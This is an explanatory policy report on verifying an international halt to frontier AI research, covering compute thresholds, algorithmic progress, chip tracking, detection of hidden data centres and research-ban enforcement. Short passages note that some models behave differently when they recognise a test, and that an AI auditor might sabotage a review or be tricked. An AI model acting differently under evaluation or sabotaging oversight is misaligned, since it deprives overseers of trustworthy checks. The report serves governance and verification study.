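The formula assumes that AI can do every part of the research, that λ and β stay constant and that only research effort is scarce. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses an even simpler version, in which capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level. Lermen acknowledges that this assumes AI will overcome slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

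Some research tasks may still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better software. AI researchers need less computing power, and they can do tasks that only humans could do before. In the paper's model, a lot of work on one task cannot make up for too little on another. A hidden project with a handful of human experts could then run thousands of AI copies and still be held up by the experts' share of the work.

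AI may also be much better at improving some parts of its software than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. As that step needs fewer resources, the other accounts for nearly all the resources used, and progress stalls. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses its chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. They call the likely result a "growth spurt", which a hidden site could have without coming near a decisive lead.

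A large company can also use better AI to get more hardware. Tom Davidson and three co-authors have modelled this loop, in which more capable AI earns money that buys more chips, which in turn produce more capable AI. A covert project would struggle to do this, because selling its AI would attract attention and the coalition would be tracking new chips. Assuming fixed compute is therefore probably more accurate for a hidden site than for an open company.

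### What a stolen frontier model changes

The comparison between a small site and a large laboratory assumed that both start with the same software. A violator that had to build this software itself would start far behind. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, based on a comparison in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). A thousand H100s would need between nine months and eight years for a run of that size, though a violator that stole the software would not need to do the run.

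In the growth model, stealing software raises A but doesn't change C. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5 and the small site takes ten years to make its software ten times better. If its software were a tenth as good as the laboratory's, stealing the laboratory's would save it ten years. It would still improve its software at only a tenth of the laboratory's rate, because it could run only 1% as many copies. If λ is larger than β, the theft would also raise the site's growth rate.

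A thief who took only the weights would not get all of this benefit, because the methods and data for training a better model are in the company's code and records. The stolen model could help reconstruct them, but that would take research time. A violator with a very capable stolen model but little hardware would start months or years ahead, then progress slowly unless it found much more efficient methods or more chips.

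### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Researchers usually have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If experiments are what limit progress, extra copies of an AI would mostly be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can readily make up for less of the other, and complements if it cannot. AI researchers might substitute thought for compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing only the most promising ones and running them at a small scale. Sceptics reply that even well-chosen ideas must eventually pass large tests. Whitfill and Wu express how readily one input can replace the other as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

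If σ is above 1, growth in Whitfill and Wu's model becomes explosive when λ exceeds β, the same condition as in the simple formula. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps useful research effort. Growth can then become explosive only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

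One attempt to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

But the companies' models also grew enormously, and researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The new estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

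The data are not good enough to show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a change over the decade could distort both results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu refer readers to Davidson's summary of the arguments on either side. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that the severity of the bottleneck is "not publicly established".

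AI companies could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive. The companies could also ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The pessimistic estimate may be less of an obstacle for a hidden site than it looks, because it applies to experiments near the size of the largest models. A violator could aim for smaller models, which would need smaller experiments. The question is then whether small experiments can lead to anything important.

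### What researchers have discovered with small clusters

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, listed 36 innovations in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Using the papers that introduced them, he estimated how many operations the published experiments for each innovation took in total and how fast the hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, half the number that the draft would leave unregistered. About half would also have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Scher puts that amount at around 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about two days.

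The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which one H100 could do in little more than a day.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. But they could still need many chips. For example, ZeRO, which divides a model among machines, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

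Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He counted only published experiments, however, and researchers may have used far more compute on ideas that failed or on later tests with larger models. He also left out the secret methods of closed laboratories and everything developers do after initial training. But researchers with little compute would learn to use it more carefully, so they could need less than the published totals.

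The hardware used for a typical innovation also became about 2.1 times as powerful each year, far faster than chips became cheaper. If this continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A limit of 16 H100s would then block much more than it would have in the past, assuming that the trend reflects what research needs and not just what well-funded researchers had available.

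Barnett gives every innovation the same weight, but a few may account for most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates how much each innovation reduced the compute needed for a given result, and attributes 88% of the gains in its extrapolation to two changes. One was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. The benefit of both grows with the amount of compute, so they help a small training run much less than a large one.

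This is compatible with Barnett's result. One machine was enough to invent the transformer, but its full value appeared only when companies trained much larger models. A small site could make a similar discovery without being able to exploit it, or dismiss a good idea because it looked unimpressive in a small test. Scher cites practitioners who say that many other ideas work in small experiments but disappoint at scale. A violator without the hardware to test ideas at scale would waste part of its effort on these.

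Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may have driven most of the measured progress. If so, a cap on the size of training runs would by itself slow algorithmic progress more than Barnett's count implies. But their estimate is extrapolated from smaller experiments and covers only past progress, so it cannot rule out a future method that works well on little hardware.

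### How a fixed threshold erodes

Algorithmic progress would gradually undermine a fixed limit on training. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls a hundredfold, a project that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 10²². The training time on 16 H100s falls from five years to 18 days.

The table shows how soon this would happen at different rates of progress. The rates of 6, 16 and 60 illustrate what would follow if AI sped up research.

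| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall | What the rate represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years | Initial training, small models |
| 2.5 times | 5.0 years | Initial training, largest models |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | The estimate behind the MIRI draft |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | Threefold progress sped up by 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | A 2026 estimate for all training methods |
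| 16 times | 1.7 years | Threefold progress sped up by 2.5 |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | Threefold progress sped up by 3.7 |

The figures for small and large models come from Gundlach and colleagues, as Cunningham and colleagues report them. The lower rate is probably the better guide to what someone could do below a strict limit, although it leaves out later stages of training. The threefold rate is uncertain. Lermen gives it as the required compute halving every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The hundredfold fall could therefore take from about three to eight years, even if AI did not speed up research.

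DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a single step can reduce the computing power needed to train a model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that its training took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while a Llama model of similar or lower quality took 30.8 million hours on better chips. A thousand chips could complete DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months. The paper acknowledges that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

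The coalition could lower its limits, but to keep up with threefold progress a year, it would have to cut the largest unregistered cluster it allows from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it were possible.

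Small developers now fall behind partly because their rivals keep buying hardware. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If a treaty froze training, a violator would only have to reach a fixed level of capability, and each improvement in methods would bring it closer to that level.

### Why a research ban would slow the erosion

The research ban in the MIRI draft would reduce the number of people working on more efficient training, since most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, an estimate he calls speculative.

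In the growth model, if progress starts at threefold a year and λ is 1, cutting effort to that range would stretch the hundredfold fall from 4.2 years to between 42 and 420 years. If λ is 0.5, the fall would take between 13 and 42 years. A research ban could thus delay the fall by decades, but perhaps not many if research effort has strongly diminishing returns.

A ban would also stop researchers from sharing results. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3, and even this may overstate its share, because companies tend to cite their own work. A hidden project could still use everything published before the ban, but would have to make each new discovery itself. Secrecy at the leading companies could have a similar effect even without a treaty. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with little compute would catch up much more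 slowly if these companies kept their improvements to themselves, but would still catch up in the long run as long as some shared progress continued.

These estimates assume that people do the research. A violator that could run enough AI copies would use them to replace some of the researchers who obeyed the ban, since the threat of prison doesn't deter AI. The violator's progress would then depend on its own hardware, λ and the experiment bottleneck. A ban would be much more effective if it came into force before anyone had such AI.

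### Training spread over many sites

A violator might divide a large cluster into many small ones. About sixty sites with 16 H100s each would together have nearly the same raw computing power as one site with a thousand. Spreading the chips this way would not make the project legal under the MIRI draft, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are.

Spreading a training run across distant sites makes it less efficient, because the chips must repeatedly combine their results. Data centres connect chips with very fast links, but over ordinary internet connections the chips would spend much of their time waiting. Researchers have developed methods that need less communication, in which each site trains separately for a while before the sites combine their results. Barnett cites the method DiLoCo and the model INTELLECT-1 as examples, and warns that progress in this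 area could seriously weaken any regime that relies on limiting large training runs.

Exchanging less often reduces the waiting, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so some of their work can be lost when the sites combine it. If these losses halved the useful output of a thousand chips (the halving is an invented figure), a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two months instead of one, which a patient violator could accept. The losses would matter more if they grew with the number of sites or the size of the model, or if the project had to run many large experiments before finding a method worth using.

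Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research on such methods, along with research on training designed to evade the thresholds. They also limit the memory of unregistered clusters to that of 16 H100s, to make it harder to train a large model in pieces.

These measures would be less effective against a project that used the sites to run AI models as researchers. With the methods of 2025, running a finished model requires much less communication between chips than training one. Copies at different sites could work on separate problems and exchange only their conclusions, so the project would lose little by spreading them out. It would need fast connections again only when it found something worth training at scale.

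## Detecting hidden data centres and hidden research

Every project described so far, however small, needs chips, a building with power and cooling, and someone or something to do the forbidden work. Verification, which gives one party justified confidence that another is complying, can start from any of these. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: bringing newly made chips under control, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure that controlled chips do nothing forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus on chips already under control. Yet they expect the search for existing chips to fail first, as dangerous work requires less hardware over time.

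### Counting the chips

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Three companies make the high-speed memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex.

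Scher and Thiergart want governments to rely more on tracking chips than on looking for data centres, partly because the rules apply to chips. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large one would mostly find ordinary servers, some of them running classified government networks.

As far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has kept a central register of the chips already sold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Public counts are also imprecise. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimated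 total by about a million H100 equivalents, or 5%, because of an error in handling one company's chips, according to its *Changelog*. Governments with access to sales records should be able to track chips better than outsiders.

Smuggling to China is the best-studied source of untracked chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

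Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Half of these come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that the known cases were about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at similar rates. After adjusting for allegations that may be false, it arrived at about 530,000.

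On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each probably sells and got about 700,000. It adapted this method from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stocks sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. Trade statistics give some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

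If China joined an agreement, its government could probably find many of the smuggled chips, because reselling them is legal there and many dealers advertise openly. Other governments would still have to decide whether to believe its count. The smuggling figures mainly show that sales records are a poor way to track chips, even when the United States is trying to enforce a ban.

Even a small error in the count would leave a lot of computing power unaccounted for. The table assumes a world stock of 20 million H100 equivalents and the earlier rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. It shows how long the missing chips, working together without losses, would take to complete a run at the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold and one at the upper end of the largest runs of 2025.

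| Share of stock missing | H100 equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 14 days | 4 years |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 35 hours | 5 months |
| 1% | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Even a count that was 99% complete would miss enough chips for a frontier project. To rule out a hidden cluster of a thousand chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, inspectors would have to account for 99.995% of the stock. The missing chips might be scattered among thousands of owners who don't plan to break any rules, but a count can't show whether they are scattered or in one place.

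The problem also grows with delay. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months. If the stock grew at that rate, a 1% gap of 200,000 H100 equivalents would become about 500,000 a year later. Once an agreement tracked every new chip, the gap would stop growing, and the remaining task would be to find the chips that owners had hidden earlier.

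### Finding the sites

A verifier who cannot account for every chip can look for the buildings that house the chips. Chips turn electricity into heat that the building must remove, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard cooling equipment as the feature that best distinguishes data centres from other buildings.

| H100 equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
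| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but a row of cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd from above. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment is the same as on a mid-sized office building. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

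A test by Joshua Clymer fits this pattern. His program for recognising data centres in satellite images identified every facility in his sample that drew more than 10 MW and missed all four that drew less, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A worldwide search would also produce false alarms. If it covered a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 buildings that were not data centres.

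Electricity records are another way to narrow the search. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. The world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, according to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. A load of 0.1 MW is common among mid-sized businesses, which number in the millions.

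Specialists disagree about how well electricity use can reveal hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible too. They suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful because they are considering smaller sites. Five thousand H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a site. They also think a government could secretly arrange a supply of hundreds of megawatts, though not easily.

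Power use becomes a weaker clue to a hidden data centre as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. After five years, hardware equal to 10,000 H100s would draw about 1 MW instead of 10 MW. An agreement that controlled new chips would slow this change, since a hidden site would be limited to the hardware it had when the controls began.

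People may notice data centres that satellites miss, because somebody has to apply for building permits, sell the servers, install the cooling and maintain the machines. Epoch AI combined permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that house about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing builders and technicians, running sting operations against illegal dealers and paying owners who hand in their chips, including broken ones that might otherwise be repaired and used elsewhere. These methods work less well for small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer documents.

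These size estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a capable government could hide a facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They also say that their own work under-investigates concealment. The usual claim that satellites can find data centres above 10 MW is therefore reasonable for a careless company, but it has not been shown for a capable government hiding a site, which is the violator that matters most.

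### Checking what declared chips do

Most chips would be in data centres that their owners had declared. Inspectors would first have to make sure the chips stayed there. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could do this now by counting a random sample of chips and installing cameras and perimeter controls. Each government would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

A less intrusive option is for each chip to prove its location remotely. The chip answers signals from servers at known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys against a skilled state. They expect more secure chips to take at least two years to develop.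 A separate security processor, sealed with an existing chip in a tamper-proof case, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator logs all its work and proves that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the rate used above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000. If inspectors confirmed 95% of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 would be too few for the run, but if they confirmed only 90%, the remaining 720,000 would be enough. Even at 95%, two months of unconfirmed hours would be enough, so inspectors would have to add them up over time and across sites.

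To check the log, inspectors could repeat some of the jobs and compare the results. If 1% of the entries were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time. But the repeated jobs may contain trade or military secrets, so they would have to run in a data centre that both sides trusted, and no such data centre exists yet.

If connections between chips were restricted, inspectors could avoid looking at the code. For example, chips could have fast links within groups of 128, but each group's link to the outside could be limited to a speed that is enough for text and too slow for the exchanges that large training runs require. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing technology. But like the MIRI draft's limits on training, it would not stop finished models from doing AI research.

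Aggregate compute figures have a similar weakness. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, argues that inspectors can learn little about whether a state is following the rules from the total FLOP of a training run or the ratio of training to inference. It proposes requiring tamper-resistant evidence about each job instead.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, work out how states could provide such evidence without revealing their secrets. They deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even this secret work. Their scheme has four steps:

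1. When a data centre runs a job, its hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that matches only that job's code and data but does not reveal them.
2. The operator later sends the code and data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. The neutral centre checks that they match the commitment, so the operator cannot substitute an innocent job.
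4. It runs the other side's tests, which can also stay secret, and releases only the results.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Devices in the network could also produce them by recording all the traffic between machines. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years. The outside devices can be simple enough for both sides to inspect, whereas nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

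The report classifies agreements by how well states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify a joint project that pooled their resources. They cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues expect this to become possible within five years, and perhaps within a few. The report rates a system for detecting AI emergencies as "maybe" verifiable after five years. Rules for AI in weapons would remain hard to verify, partly because armies don't want to show rivals how their weapons work.

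Scher and Thiergart sound more cautious. They believe states could verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, but only with substantial political will. They say most of the methods they survey need years of development. In the meantime, states could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. The two studies are not fully independent, since Scher is also one of the Oxford report's many authors.

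Both sets of preparation times could be too short if AI improves quickly. Scher and Thiergart note that security planners now regard an operation by about 1,000 people as the most serious kind of cyberattack. A state with human-level AI might put 100,000 AI workers on the same task. Security hardware also takes years to replace once somebody has broken it. Defenders could use AI too, but they would need it in place before the attack.

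The Oxford scheme is promising for declared data centres, but it also wouldn't help much with undeclared ones, because it requires inspectors to examine the hardware and monitor it continuously. To find undeclared sites, Harack and colleagues would rely on satellite images, intelligence and data on power infrastructure. They add that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to control these cards too or limit what they can do.

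### Looking for the research itself

Research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. It may consist of a few people, some code and experiments on chips that have a legitimate use. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project with excellent security, a well-known AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or others with few resources who may be ideologically motivated. He expects the third group to progress slowly unless it discovers a new approach to AI.

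He lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, would make compliance more likely but are not verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Methods | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, searches | Somebody has to talk or leave a clue |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, advance approval of research | They miss work done elsewhere |
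| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, screening of AI output | They miss undeclared chips |
| Spread of capable AI | 3 | Protection of model weights and secret methods | They cannot recall what has already leaked |

Hidden research is easier to detect because few people have the skills to do it, probably tens of thousands by Scher's estimate. Authorities could regularly interview that many people, but they could not interview the tens of millions who work as software engineers or at AI chip companies.

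The threat of prison would also shrink the group. If his speculative figure of 1% to 10% of former effort is right, a field of 20,000 researchers would shrink to the equivalent of 200 to 2,000. The law would deter company employees and most academics, but it would have much less effect on a project run by the government that enforces it. The remaining effort might therefore be mostly in the projects that are hardest to find.

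Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding covert projects. An agreement could provide anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for informants and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a covert project may have few employees, chosen for their loyalty, which makes a report less likely. If each employee has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people has about a 92% chance of being exposed within a year, and one with ten people has about a 5% chance.

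Interviews could help, but people can lie. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that these tests reliably identify people with something to hide. Scher would use the results only as a reason to investigate further. Authorities should also read the public literature, because researchers may expose themselves by publishing results or organising events, though a careful state project would avoid both.

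Resident auditors could watch the work at declared companies every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI research is harder to watch than a power plant, however, because researchers can continue a project at home. Scher suggests monitoring software on work computers and secure offices without personal devices, but these would not cover what employees do elsewhere. Auditors may also leak commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues think an agreement should not depend on human inspectors alone, because they are too unreliable and pose too many security risks, though states could deploy them much sooner than new hardware.

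AI could review far more material than human auditors could read. It would search a company's code, experiment logs and research documents for forbidden work and show inspectors only possible violations. This works only if the company submits everything, which outsiders would find difficult to confirm. The AI would also have to resist attempts to trick it and have no tendency to sabotage the review, but the treaty it helps enforce would exist partly because people do not know how to make AI reliable.

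Challenge inspections let inspectors search a suspected site at short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request one anywhere in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher proposes that an international judge approve the search warrants. Research tends to produce records, so a search may find notes and experiment logs even if the chips are gone, but inspectors first have to know where to look. Politics is also an obstacle, since no state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection.

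Inspectors could also detect hidden research indirectly, by reviewing all training code run on large, monitored clusters. A covert group with few chips might develop a new training method and then want to use it on such a cluster, where an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Even if nobody had found the project, the review would at least keep its discovery off the world's largest computers. Inspectors could test new models for unexplained gains in ability too, but only if they had access to the models, and some models now behave differently when they recognise a test.

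### Why automation cuts both ways

Most of these methods were designed to detect people. A covert project now needs both experts and chips, so a spy, a jealous colleague or an unusual hire might expose it. Scher writes that once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips. In the example above, replacing 490 of 500 employees with AI would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 92% to 5%. Copies of an AI system don't produce the evidence that employees can, such as resignations, asylum requests and payroll records. Smaller models can also run on ordinary consumer hardware.

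Inspectors could watch AI systems much more closely than people, because reading everything a model writes would raise fewer legal and moral objections than reading every message a scientist writes. Many AI companies already screen their models' conversations for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Automating research might therefore make forbidden work easier to detect at declared data centres, since the work would consist of text that a program can search.

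Users or models could evade screening by disguising forbidden work, and a company would find it hard to prove to outsiders that it screens everything. A stricter rule would allow chips to run only approved models, but nobody can yet establish that a model is incapable of AI research. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

More fundamentally, screening covers only declared chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so screening would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored practically every relevant cluster. Scher therefore calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for a research ban. He would also try to stop anyone from building AI that can do AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. Where such AI already exists, governments would have to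 keep its weights from spreading, but he doubts that company security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it may be too late to prevent the development of such AI.

### What a search would find at each size

Scher and colleagues propose to bring clusters under monitoring in stages, starting with the largest. Their deadlines roughly match how long each cluster would take to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, which they estimate by assuming fast chips. The ratings apply to checking what other states have declared.

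| H100 equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline | Satellite and aerial images | Sales records and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Very useful |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | Not useful | Not useful |

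Inspectors could reliably find new chip production and large, undisguised sites. They could also confirm that declared chips had stayed in place and, within a few years, might be able to confirm what those chips were computing. Because most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, this would quickly bring most of the world's AI computing power under control.

Detecting a hidden data centre with the equivalent of about 100 to 10,000 H100s would depend more on records and people than on satellites. A company that bought its chips openly would probably not stay hidden for long. A state project might, especially if it had acquired the chips before the agreement and needed few staff. Scher and colleagues rate sales records and whistleblowers highly as ways to detect such projects, but these ratings are their judgement, and nobody has measured how often either would expose one.

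Below that size, law-abiding owners would register their chips, and sting operations might catch some illegal traders. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100s, which was enough for about half of the innovations Barnett examined. If someone ran a capable AI researcher on such a cluster, there might be no unusual building, no large electricity bill and no colleague to report it.

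## Countries that stay outside the agreement

A company in a country that never joined the agreement could openly do the research the agreement forbids in a large data centre, and foreign inspectors would have no right to enter. The member countries would probably know about the project, but they would still have to find a way to stop it.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the 2025 draft agreement, answers this objection in an essay on LessWrong. The team concedes that a halt that isn't global cannot remove the danger entirely, since one reckless project outside it could undo everyone else's restraint. It still thinks an agreement with some countries missing could work if the members control the supply of advanced chips.

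### What a permissive country attracts

Developers who must pay for inspections and wait for approval have a reason to move to a country that requires neither. MIRI's team expects the companies that stay to lose business to less careful rivals abroad, and to lobby their governments against joining the agreement. Companies in countries outside the agreement would lobby too, because they could earn huge profits from advanced AI and would never have to pay damages for a disaster that killed everyone.

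A company can also move its AI work to another country without relocating. Chinese firms that could not buy the best American chips have rented them in data centres in third countries. On 16 November 2026, four years after the first restrictions on sales to China, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The work could still move to a country that is not on the list.

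A member government could also comply at home while secretly paying for research in a country that inspectors cannot enter. MIRI's team worries that this possibility would undermine trust among members.

Researchers may be the easiest to move. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, but far fewer have led frontier projects. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. If he is right, a country that hired 15 of them would have at least a tenth of the world's total.

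The annotated treaty accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI and closely resembles the MIRI draft. The treaty would forbid members to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and inspectors could track where former AI researchers live and work. MIRI's team also proposes paying these researchers to move into safer research, so that a foreign government would have to outbid the coalition. Researchers who went abroad anyway would risk arrest only if they travelled to a member state or their new country handed them over.

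Losing researchers to countries outside the agreement will matter less as AI takes over more of the research. But an emigrant could then bring a copy of a capable model, which would be more useful than the emigrant's own skills to a country with enough chips to run it.

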